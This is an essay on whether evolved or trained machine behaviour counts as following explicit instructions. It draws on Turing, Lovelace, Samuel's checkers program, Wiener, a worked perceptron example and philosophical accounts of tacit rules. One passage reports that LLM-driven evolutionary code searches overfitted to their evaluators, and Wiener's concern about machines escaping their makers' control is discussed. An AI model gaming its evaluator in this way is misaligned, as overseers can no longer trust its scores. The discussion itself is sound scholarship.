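# Whether evolved or learned behaviour counts as following explicit instructions

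## How behaviour gets into a machine

Computers carry out stored instructions, so people often say that they do only what somebody told them to do. This is true of a payroll program. If it deducts the wrong tax, somebody wrote the wrong rule, and a reader of the code can find it. It is much less clear that this is true of a robot whose gait came from simulated evolution, or of a language model that writes sonnets, because no line of code describes the gait or the sonnet. Both still run on ordinary processors, and their designers made many decisions. Whether their behaviour counts as following instructions depends on what "told" means, which is easier to see after looking at how the behaviour arose.

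### Writing the rules

A machine instruction is an elementary operation that the processor carries out. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a typical example: add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in 4302. In the machine this would be coded as 6809430217, where the first eight digits identify the two positions and the final 17 identifies the operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on what a position contains, so that the machine can repeat the same steps until a condition holds.

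Turing described programming as starting from a person who already does the job by fixed rules. The programmer asks that person for the method, translates the answer into a table of instructions and puts the table into the machine. Programmers now write in languages closer to algebra, and other programs translate their code into machine instructions, but somebody still has to supply the method.

Writing a program by hand is slow. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might write a program able to pass for a human in typed conversation, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program and then teaching it.

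### Evolving a design

To use evolutionary search, researchers need a way to score attempts, but they don't need to know how to do the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers in the field, describes the usual loop. The program holds a population of candidates, each a piece of data that encodes a design. It copies them, changes the copies at random, scores the results, keeps the better ones and repeats. The fitness function, which computes the score, expresses the researcher's goal as a number. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. If the best three of twenty controllers walk forty centimetres, the next generation consists of altered copies of those three. After enough rounds the population may contain a good walker, although nobody entered any facts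 about how to walk.

Some experiments use no fitness function. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time or storage space, where whatever copies itself successfully persists. The researcher writes the rules of the environment but sets no goal for the organisms, so the claim that they do as they were told cannot rest on a stated goal.

In recent systems a language model often proposes the changes, replacing random perturbation, so the variation is no longer blind. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of this kind, containing 10,672 distinct programs. A person supplies a task description and an evaluator that runs and scores each program, and the model writes the edits, so a request in ordinary language guides the search alongside the score. About 30% of the lines that the search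 added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, which a programmer working from a plan would rarely do. A better score could come from a new algorithm, retuned constants or overfitting to the evaluator. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the competitive-programming runs on private tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In Peng, Lan and colleagues' *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the model also designs and runs experiments on a candidate between evaluations, and it finds better programs than the same system without the experiments.

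### Adjusting weights

The third route is training. A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Changing the weights changes how the network responds. Training code adjusts them step by step to improve an objective, the score by which training (or evolutionary search) selects among behaviours. In training, the objective is usually a loss, a measure of error that should go down. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already adjusting its own numbers in the 1950s.

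In a gradient step, the code calculates for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. For example, a network might have a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies its input. For an input of 2 it outputs 1, and the target is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2, and raising the weight lowers it at a rate of 4 per unit. The code raises the weight by a tenth of that rate, from 0.5 to 0.9, so the output becomes 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.72. Training repeats this step.

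Training adjusts the billions of weights in a large model by the same kind of step it uses in a small one. OpenAI's engineers design the rules of training and leave the particular behaviours to emerge, according to the company's paper *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what the weights do. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, and in one of them found a circuit that closes a string of Python code with the right quotation mark. The circuit detects which kind of mark opened the string and copies it to the end. A programmer might well have written the same rule, but the model learned it in training. Researchers have not interpreted large parts of the computation, even in these simplified models.

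### One unit learns AND, then OR

The smallest useful example is a single threshold unit, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 under the name "perceptron". It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0. Keller (2025), in *The Perceptron*, a lecture for Edinburgh students, shows a convenient trick: give the unit an extra input that never changes, and the threshold becomes one more weight to learn. The unit below has a constant input of 1 and two ordinary inputs, so it has three weights. All of them start at zero. This is the whole of the training code, in plain words:

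```
repeat until a full pass brings no mistake:
    for each labelled case:
        total  = sum of (weight × input)
        output = 1 if total > 0, otherwise 0
        new weight = old weight + (target − output) × input
```

If the output is right, target minus output is 0 and the weights don't change. If the unit gives 0 where the label is 1, every weight whose input is 1 goes up by 1, which raises the total for that case. If it gives 1 where the label is 0, those weights go down by 1. The update has the same form as the gradient step above (error times input), but a threshold has no useful slope, so the rule needs a separate justification.

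AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The code cycles through the four labelled cases in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), with targets 0, 0, 0 and 1. Only mistakes change anything, and the code makes ten of them.

| Pass | Inputs | Target | Total | Output | New weights (constant, first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
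| 2 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (1,1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1, 2, 1 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1, 2, 2 |
| 5 | (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2, 2, 1 |

On the sixth pass the unit gets every case right and the code stops. With weights of −2, 2 and 1, only the inputs (1,1) bring the total above zero.

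Nobody chose those numbers. The weight of 2 on the first input results from four increases and two decreases, and it exceeds the weight on the second input only because (0,1) precedes (1,0) in the list. Swapping those two cases gives weights of −2, 1 and 2. A textbook version of the exercise, McGraw Hill's *Hand-worked Example and MATLAB Simulation* (2004), counts a total of exactly zero as a mistake and ends at −4, 3 and 2. Those weights also compute AND on the four cases, but they disagree with −2, 2 and 1 about an input such as (1, 0.4), which has no label.

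Suppose we change two labels, so that (0,1) and (1,0) have the target 1, but leave the code unchanged. Starting again from zero, the unit makes four mistakes before its parameters settle at 0, 1 and 1. It now computes OR, giving 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The code doesn't contain the words AND or OR, or any rule of the form "give 1 if both inputs are 1".

The update always reaches weights that make no mistakes if a straight line can separate the cases labelled 1 from the cases labelled 0. In *Perceptrons*, Greenwald and Ewing (2026) credit this theorem to Minsky and Papert. The function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, does not meet the condition. If *c* is the weight on the constant input and *a* and *b* are the other two weights, XOR requires *c* ≤ 0, *c* + *a* > 0, *c* + *b* > 0 and *c* + *a* + *b* ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions and subtracting *c* gives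 *c* + *a* + *b* > −*c*. Since *c* ≤ 0, −*c* is at least 0, so this contradicts the last condition. With the labels for XOR, the code above would run for ever, and the unit would never match all its labels even though the processor carried out each instruction correctly.

### What the designer might be said to have told it

In the AND run the processor carried out machine instructions: it fetched numbers, multiplied, added and compared. If "told" refers to these instructions, the unit did exactly what it was told, but so does every working computer, including one running a program full of mistakes. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, points out that someone who looked only at execution would see little difference between a trained network and a hand-written program. The two differ in how people make, understand and check them. Whoever put a constant in a hand-written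 program can be asked why it is there, but finding out why a network has a particular weight means going back through its training. This is easy for the 2 in the example, since it only requires reading the table, but impractical for a model with billions of weights.

The designer also supplied the training code and its objective, which was to reduce the mismatch between output and label. The objective was the same for AND and OR. It directs how the weights change but does not specify what the unit will end up doing. Turing saw that some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so cannot change when it learns. He answered that the rules that change are more limited and only temporary. In the example, the update line stays fixed, while the weights, which determine how the unit responds, change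 after every mistake.

The function entered the machine only through the four labels in the data, so the old saying is easiest to defend here. For inputs of 0 and 1, the labels give the required output in every possible situation, and it would be odd to deny that someone who writes out the full table for AND has said what the unit should do. But a full table is feasible only because the example is tiny. Nobody can list the right reply to every sentence a user might type, and the score for the walking robot lists no movements at all.

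A prompt instruction is an instruction in ordinary language that someone gives to a trained model when using it. The unit can't take one, but a third ordinary input can serve as a crude substitute. The eight labelled training cases then have targets that follow AND when the third input is 0 and OR when it is 1. A straight cut still separates the cases (a weight of 1 on each ordinary input and −1.5 on the constant will do), so the same code will learn them, and a user can then get AND or OR by setting the third input. The setting works like an order, but the unit has simply learned to give 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, and under that description the third input counts the same as the other two. Turing made the more ambitious suggestion of using rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders in a language. In his scheme, as in this example, an order has its effect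 only because earlier training has made the machine respond to it.

Learned behaviour can fit the training data and still not be what the designer wanted. Suppose the designer wants AND but mistypes one label and gives (1,0) the target 1. After two corrections the unit settles at 0, 1 and 0, so it copies its first input and ignores the second. The processor has made no error, the training code works and the output agrees with the data in every case, but the designer does not have AND. Experienced researchers run into this problem on a larger scale. Lehman and colleagues report that they often find, from what evolves, that they had asked for something far from what they thought they were asking for.

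The claim that an evolved or trained machine only did what it was told depends on what counts as its instructions. If they are the machine instructions, the claim is true of any computer that is not broken. If they are the objective and the data, the claim depends on how much a designer has to state before the resulting behaviour counts as stated too. If they are the prompt, it depends on how training has changed the machine's response to words. The question is in which of these senses, if any, evolved or learned behaviour follows instructions.

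## The claim that a machine can only do what it is told

Set out as an argument, the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer does nothing except carry out its instructions.
2. People wrote those instructions.
3. So whatever a computer does, people told it to do.

The first premise needs an exception for broken hardware. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where a machine in working order types something false, such as "0 = 1". Apart from such faults, the first premise is nearly a definition of a computer. The second premise is true of the payroll program and of the training code that learned AND. It is less obviously true of the evolutionary coding runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, where a language model wrote the programs, but a defender can point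 to the people who wrote the code that trained the model.

The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. An instruction typically tells the machine to do something with whatever a storage position contains, so the result depends on the contents as well as the instruction. This is why the same training code produced AND from one set of labels and OR from another. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add either that people also supplied everything the instructions work on, or that anyone who supplies a procedure has told the machine to do whatever the procedure leads to. Neither addition is silly, and much of the dispute since the nineteenth century has been about the second.

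### What Lovelace wrote

People usually trace the claim to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes. In Note G she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

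Turing pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". As she wrote it, the sentence means that the engine can do any task we know how to order, which leaves open what else it might do. With "only" added, it would mean that we must have known how to order anything the engine does.

Although the word is missing from her sentence, Lovelace did mean to set a limit on the engine. Her remark about originating comes just before that sentence, and just after it she adds that the engine can follow analysis but has no power of anticipating analytical truths. The limit was on where methods and ideas come from, and she did not think people had to know the results in advance. In Note F she had observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations, and she thought this might turn out to be its greatest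 value.

Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and early computer expert, discussed Lovelace's passage in a 1949 book. As Turing quotes him, Hartree thought it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or acquire something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He considered whether this was possible an open and exciting question, though the machines built or planned in Lovelace's day did not seem to have this property.

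Turing agreed and went further. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can learn, the engine could have learned too, given a suitable program. Turing added that this probably never occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and that they were not obliged to claim all that could be claimed. If he was right, Lovelace's sentence is still true, but it no longer rules out very much, because learning becomes one of the things we know how to order a machine to do.

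### Turing's replies

Turing gave four replies, of uneven quality, to various forms of the claim. The first was to the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out what they would do or had done so in a hurry. For example, he might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result of the experiment.

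That answers the variant but not the three-step argument. Payslips can surprise a programmer who mistyped a tax rate, but the program has still done what he wrote. Turing gave a better example when answering a different objection. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict one for an untried number. Outsiders could not predict what the program would do, but the machine was clearly doing what it had been told.

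Turing thought the claim that machines can never surprise us rests on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to. They assume that a mind which has a fact has all its consequences at the same moment. This assumption is false, though often convenient. That bears on whether someone who states a procedure has also stated everything that follows from it.

Suppose Anna asks a clerk to write down the first prime number above a million, and the clerk writes 1,000,003. Anna did not know the number, but it would be strange to deny that she asked for it. A defender of the claim can therefore reasonably say that telling extends to consequences nobody foresaw. The example works because Anna's request sets a standard, which anyone who can do the arithmetic can use to check the answer. But a result can follow from what a person wrote without being what that person asked for.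 The weights of −2, 2 and 1 in the AND example followed from what the designer supplied, but the designer had not asked for them under any description, and other weights that compute AND would have served just as well.

The third reply is Turing's distinction between a learning machine's fixed rules and the short-lived ones that learning changes. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States and left the reader to draw it. One reading is that the Constitution lays down how Congress makes laws, and Congress then passes and repeals tax laws under it. The framers settled how tax laws would be made without writing this year's income tax, much as a programmer writes the update rule without writing the weights it produces.

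The word "instructions" could mean either the fixed rules or the rules that determine how the machine responds once it has learned. People wrote the fixed rules, but what the machine ends up doing also depends on the examples. People did not write the learned rules. The two premises alone do not establish the conclusion in either case.

Turing conceded that the fixed rules describe completely how the machine will react, whatever its history. A defender of the claim can also object to the parallel with legislators, who use their own judgement when they make a law, whereas an update rule gives the same weights every time it is applied to the same examples in the same order. That is a fair criticism of the parallel, but it does not show that the machine only does what it is told, because the programmer may not have chosen the examples. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element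 in a learning machine, and in that case the code and the examples together do not determine the outcome.

Turing also replied that a learning machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary calculation, by contrast, a computer's user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said is a struggle to form. He therefore found it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

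The reply that a teacher may be unable to follow what happens inside a learning machine works against the words "know how", but less well against "told". A mother who sends her son out for milk has told him to go, even though she knows nothing about the nerve cells that get him to the shop. Her ignorance shows only that she did not tell him how to move his legs. In the same way, the teacher did not specify the steps but may still have specified the result.

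### The checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, people could argue about a working example. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, finished his first checkers program that learned in 1955, demonstrated it on television in February 1956 and described it at length in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959.

The program chose its moves by looking at the possible continuations at least three moves ahead, and as many as twenty when there were captures to follow up. It scored the position at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of measures of the board's features, such as control of the centre. Each measure had a coefficient that determined how much it counted and whether it counted for or against.

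Samuel tried two ways of making this program learn. The first was rote learning, in which the program stored positions and their scores. Each stored score came from a three-move search, so if the same position turned up at the end of another three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening and handled most endings well, but its middle game hardly improved.

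The second method changed the scoring itself. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its coefficients after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same ones for a whole game. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had saved for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the later score was higher, the terms that had counted in favour of the earlier position probably deserved more weight, and those that had counted against it deserved less. Alpha kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of the discrepancy, and set the coefficients from these correlations. It used only sixteen of the 38 available terms at a time. A term that repeatedly ranked last moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. If Alpha was winning, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring.

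Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the search, the list of terms and the procedure for adjusting them. He also fixed one term, the relative number of pieces, with each king counting as one and a half ordinary men. He said the sign of this term was in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned to get better at giveaway checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

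Samuel explained that the compulsory piece term also prevented a second problem. Alpha's adjustments favoured any scoring under which early scores agreed with later ones, and a term that counted the squares on the board would have produced perfect agreement while having nothing to do with good play.

The program worked out everything else about the scoring: which sixteen terms to use, how much each should count, and in which direction. After thirteen or fourteen games in the second series of tests, many of the terms proved to have started with the wrong sign. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the term with the largest coefficient combined mobility with control of the centre, and its coefficient was negative. A term that gave credit for advancing men up the board also had a negative coefficient. Samuel had not specified either preference, and he had deliberately withheld standard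 openings and other human knowledge of how to play well. He would have liked the program to invent its own terms, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so, and every feature it could take into account came from his list.

Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, but it did not master the game. Fairly good amateurs who played it partway through the first tests called it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

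Textbooks often credit Samuel's paper with defining machine learning as the field that lets computers learn "without being explicitly programmed", but the phrase does not appear in its abstract, introduction or conclusions. In the introduction, Samuel predicts more modestly that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove the need for much of the "detailed programming effort" that problems then required. This describes his own program better. By his figures, it had about 6,800 instructions, of which about 650 handled learning by generalisation. He wrote those instructions explicitly, but he did not have to decide how much each feature of a position was worth.

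### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that programs of this kind had already refuted the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he objected above all to a conclusion people drew from this view, that a machine must always remain under its makers' control and open to their interference.

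Wiener's example was Arthur Samuel's checkers machine. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play (Samuel's own figure was lower), it could beat its programmer and had thus escaped his "completely effective control". Wiener granted that the list of factors it could consider was rigid, but he found originality in its tactics and in the weighting of its strategy. He described the division of work accurately, since the program set the weights itself.

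Wiener's main argument was about speed. He allowed that, in principle, we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But that understanding might come long after the machine had finished, too late to prevent anything. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

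The bottle factory and the monkey's paw both do exactly what they were told to do, so Wiener's warning is compatible with the conclusion of the three-step argument. He needed to refute a further step, from "we told it to do this" to "we can keep it under control". The factory is a good counterexample to that step, even though nobody would call it original.

Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out nothing that has not been put in. The intentions it seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and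 people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's checkers program fits this claim fairly well. Samuel specified in advance the aim of having more pieces than the opponent, and the program derived a subsidiary aim, the penalty for advancing men, through his adjustment procedure. When two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other, no outside player contributed anything, so the resulting weights depended on what Samuel and his assistants had written and how they had set up the games. This is about as good a case for the claim as machine learning can provide. The case is weaker where Alpha learned from games against people, because their moves were also input to the program and Samuel had not chosen them. In his first tests, bad play by an opponent often misled the program, and he had to change the adjustment procedure as a result.

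Even for self-play, "put in" can mean two things. Samuel put in everything that caused the program to play as it did, but not the knowledge of how to play that well, because he did not have it. His statement is true in the first sense and false in the second, and Wiener's objection to the popular view requires only that it be false in the second. The two men's main points are compatible, because derived intentions can be unforeseen and a program can act on them before anybody understands them.

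Samuel and Wiener did disagree about the danger. Commenting on an older, more optimistic paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with the risks of automation, and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. As evidence, Samuel cited the large contribution that computers had made to human progress. His verdict was reasonable for the computers of the previous two decades, but it does not address Wiener's argument about speed. Samuel also criticised Wiener's 1952 paper for treating tasks that were merely difficult for computers as impossible, which suggests some caution about inferring future limits from present machines.

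### Accepting the claim and denying what follows

Samuel had offered his readers a choice between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical. Some researchers were willing to accept the second option, or at least to say that people and machines are alike in the relevant respect. Turing had already asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching.

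A fuller version appears in *Can Computers Think?* (1977), a Creative Computing article adapted in part from Paul Armer's essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. The article quotes "a well-known researcher", whom later writers identify as Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence. He agreed that a computer does nothing it has not been programmed to do, and even called this "indubitably true", but he thought that none of the conclusions people usually draw from it follow.

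He argues that people can think, learn and create because of a program they are born with and the changes that experience makes to it. If a computer ever does these things, it will also be because of its program. Such a program can make the system's behaviour depend heavily on the task and on signs of progress, and it can diagnose its own failures and change itself accordingly, so the behaviour need not be rigid or repetitive.

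Simon then rejected the conclusions that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer and that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do. A person may be able to write general rules for adaptive behaviour without being able to trace them through millions of operations, let alone carry out those operations in his head. The checkers program is a small example of both points, since it outplayed the man who wrote it and ended up with coefficients he had not anticipated.

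The comparison with biology settles less about who told the machine what to do. Nobody wrote the human genome, so the argument's second premise is true of computers but false of people. A defender of the argument can accept everything Simon says about intelligence and still insist that a computer, unlike a child, has a programmer. Simon shows that having a programmer does not prevent a machine from thinking, learning or surprising the programmer. He does not show that the programmer told the machine to do each thing it does, and the statement he endorses does not quite amount to that either, because being programmed in such a way that one does something is not obviously the same as being told to do it.

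In *The Thinking Computer*, Raphael (1976) argued similarly against what he called the stupid computer myth, that a computer is an "obedient intellectual slave". He accepted that the myth is literally true, because a computer always does exactly what its instructions require unless a circuit fails, but he thought this did not really restrict its intelligence. He saw the challenge as working out how to tell a computer to learn, create or invent, and was ready to bet that even Lovelace would have found that a meaningful research problem.

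Counting a general order as an instruction saves the claim but weakens it. If Samuel told his program to learn checkers, it did as it was told when it learned, but that doesn't show whether he told it to make any particular move. Similarly, a mathematics teacher who tells a class to find a proof has not dictated the proof that a pupil hands in. As an order becomes more general, it is easier to say that the machine obeyed it, but the order specifies less of what the machine did.

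The comparison with a slave can also support the opposite conclusion. Wiener observed that a slave owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but cannot have both in full. He thought that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Raphael's slave obeys in the sense that it executes its instructions, whereas Wiener was worried about whether a slave does what its master wants. A machine can execute its instructions perfectly and still not do what its master wants at all.

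### The Lovelace Test

Lovelace's denial that a machine can originate anything became the basis of a test. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci complained that trickery is encouraged by Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They said the people who build such systems know that they have only tried to fool the questioner. The three proposed a stricter test. As Research & Development World describes it, an artificial agent passes if it produces something creative and its designer cannot explain how it did so.

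This test is appealing because if the designer can trace a poem back to templates he put in himself, it seems wrong to credit the machine with originating it. The threshold unit would fail the test, since a table of ten corrections completely explains its weights. Samuel's program would probably fail too, although explaining one of its moves would mean going through sixteen coefficients and a large tree of positions.

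The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the original test lacks clear or measurable parameters. His replacement, Lovelace 2.0, gives the evaluator defined constraints, so nobody has to judge whether the result is surprising. The word "explain" causes a more basic difficulty. If a complete trace of a computation counts as an explanation, no digital computer can pass, however original its output, because whoever builds a program can record every number it computes and, with enough time, follow the record from input to output. Wiener similarly conceded that we can probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later.

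If an explanation must instead be something a person can understand, such as an account of what a particular group of weights does, then a system can pass, but whether it does depends on the state of research. Leaving creativity aside, OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit is an example. The researchers could explain in this sense how the model chose the right mark only after they found the circuit, although the model's weights had not changed.

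## What makes an instruction explicit

OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit copies the opening mark, but the model contains no sentence stating this rule, whereas a hand-written program would contain it as a line of code. Whether both have an instruction to copy the mark, or only the program does, depends on how a rule can be present in a machine. Philosophers of cognitive science drew most of the useful distinctions in the 1980s, using calculators and chess programs as examples.

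### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines explicit information in his essay "Styles of Mental Representation", and Chandler (2000) quotes the definition in *On Being Inexplicit*. By this definition, information is explicit in a system if the system contains, in the right place, a physical object that expresses it, such as a formula or a string of symbols, and a mechanism that can read the object. For example, a tax rate is explicit in a payroll program if it is in the program's data file, but not if it is only on a note stuck to the monitor, because no part of the program reads the note.

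Information is implicit if the explicit information logically implies it. A club's database that stores "every member pays £20" and "Anna is a member" implicitly contains the information that Anna pays £20, even if no query ever produces that sentence. Dennett uses a further term, "potentially explicit", for information the system could actually derive. Some implicit information is not potentially explicit. The rules of chess imply whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no computer has enough time to find out.

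Tacit information is built into a system without being stored there as a statement. In *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, Spitzer (2016) explains Dennett's example of a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up that sum or consulting a rule of arithmetic. Its engineers knew the rules and built circuits that conform to them. Spitzer says the circuitry tacitly represents how to do arithmetic because it enables the calculator to add, although nothing in the calculator reads it.

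Stated that loosely, the idea could include everything. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but they don't tacitly know them. Chandler answers that a planet's motion has no function, whereas a calculator's function is to get sums right. Spitzer also requires a function, and allows it to come from design, learning or natural selection, so a trained network can qualify.

A system's function also determines which rule people credit it with. Chandler mentions a network that learned Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. A network that has seen only a limited number of examples may only approximate the law, but people still say that it tacitly represents Ohm's law rather than the slightly different relation it computes. The name of a tacit rule may therefore come from the designer's purpose while the behaviour comes from something else, which is a reason for caution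 about such rules.

### The queen that came out early

Dennett's best-known example came from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early".

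In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) began with a possible explanation that he found boring. The code might contain a general rule telling the program to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances are common early in the game, the program will regularly write the goal "deploy the queen" into its memory. The goal is then explicit while the program runs, but someone who searched only the source code would miss it.

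In another version, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and considers the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with another piece. It will still consider the queen much too early if the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the later stages of the game, when aggressive play works well. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well under that system. Cummins calls this kind of information control-implicit, because it lies in the order in which the program does things. His simpler example is a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, even if its memory contains no statement to that effect.

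The cause of the program's early queen moves could also lie partly outside the program. Suppose it uses weak tactics to control the centre, and good opponents respond so that it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Its early queen moves then depend on how people play against it, and Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal. He compares such a program to directions to his house that give only left and right turns and the number of houses to pass. The directions lead to one particular house, but nobody can work out which one without using a map or walking the route.

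In these last two versions, the programmer wrote every line. He told the program the order in which to consider its pieces, or which tactics to use, but he did not tell it to bring its queen out early. So even without learning, a conventional program can behave in ways that none of its instructions describes.

Chandler prefers to say that the program has a tacit desire to get its queen out, because getting the queen out is a function of its behaviour. That fits badly with Cummins's versions, where the early queen moves are a side effect, and with the original anecdote, in which a designer pointed out a fault. If tacit information requires a function, the program does not tacitly represent early queen moves as a goal.

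### Who reads the rule

Cummins also considers a program that does contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Even then, he attributes the belief that the queen should be deployed early to the programmer, not the program. The program represents the positions of the pieces and uses those representations to work out its moves, but it merely executes the rule about the queen, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch".

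On an ordinary computer, the chess program's rule is also stored on the disk. Cummins points out that a separate program, the interpreter, reads the rule and carries out the chess program's code. That code is data for the interpreter, not for the chess program. If engineers built the chess program directly into circuits, it would make the same moves, but nothing would read the rule.

A rule can therefore be explicit to one part of a machine and not to another. In the AND example, the four labels were explicit information for the training code, but the finished unit never reads them.

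Dennett will attribute a belief to a machine wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Cummins agrees that such descriptions are useful, but asks what in the machine makes them true. He reserves the word "belief" for representations that the system can reason from and test against evidence.

In "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), which Steiner (2005) discusses in *Mental Explicitness*, David Kirsh argued that explicitness depends more on how quickly a system can use information than on the structure that stores it. According to Chandler, Kirsh's limit was constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the amount of material. A clerk can find the highest price on a list in ascending order by looking at the last line, but he has to read every price if the list is in random order. The prices are equally legible on both lists, but on Kirsh's view only the ordered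 list makes the highest one explicit.

Under this limit, a page of detailed written orders might not count as explicit, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean by the word. Chandler notes that interpreting a formula of ordinary logic takes longer than constant time, and long sentences likewise take longer to read than short ones. Steiner objects more generally that an account like Kirsh's describes how accessible information is to a system, not whether the system contains it.

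The dispute affects whether knowledge in a trained network's connections counts as explicit. Steiner reports that Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, whose only test is ease of use, would count it as explicit if the network can readily use it. Jerry Fodor would not, because he requires symbols with a structure of their own. Steiner requires less than Fodor does, only a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content at that moment. He still excludes the weights, since the same weights store many contents at once.

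### A table and a formula

Suppose a machine adds hours on a clock face, with twelve o'clock as 0, so that 8 + 7 gives 3. One version stores all 144 answers and looks up the one it needs. Another has a line of code that adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more. A third uses a fixed circuit. All three give the same answers, but Dennett's definitions classify them differently.

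| Machine | The fact that 8 + 7 gives 3 | The general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 144 answers | Explicit: the program reads the entry | Implicit: the entries together imply it |
| Line of code | Implicit until the program computes it | Explicit to the interpreter |
| Fixed circuit | Tacit until the answer appears | Tacit |

Whoever typed in the table told the machine that 8 + 7 gives 3, while whoever typed the line of code told it how to calculate the answer. So an error in one table entry makes one answer wrong, but changing 12 to 13 throughout the line of code makes 66 of the 144 answers wrong. Kirsh's test doesn't distinguish between the two programs, because with only twelve numbers neither needs more than a fixed number of steps.

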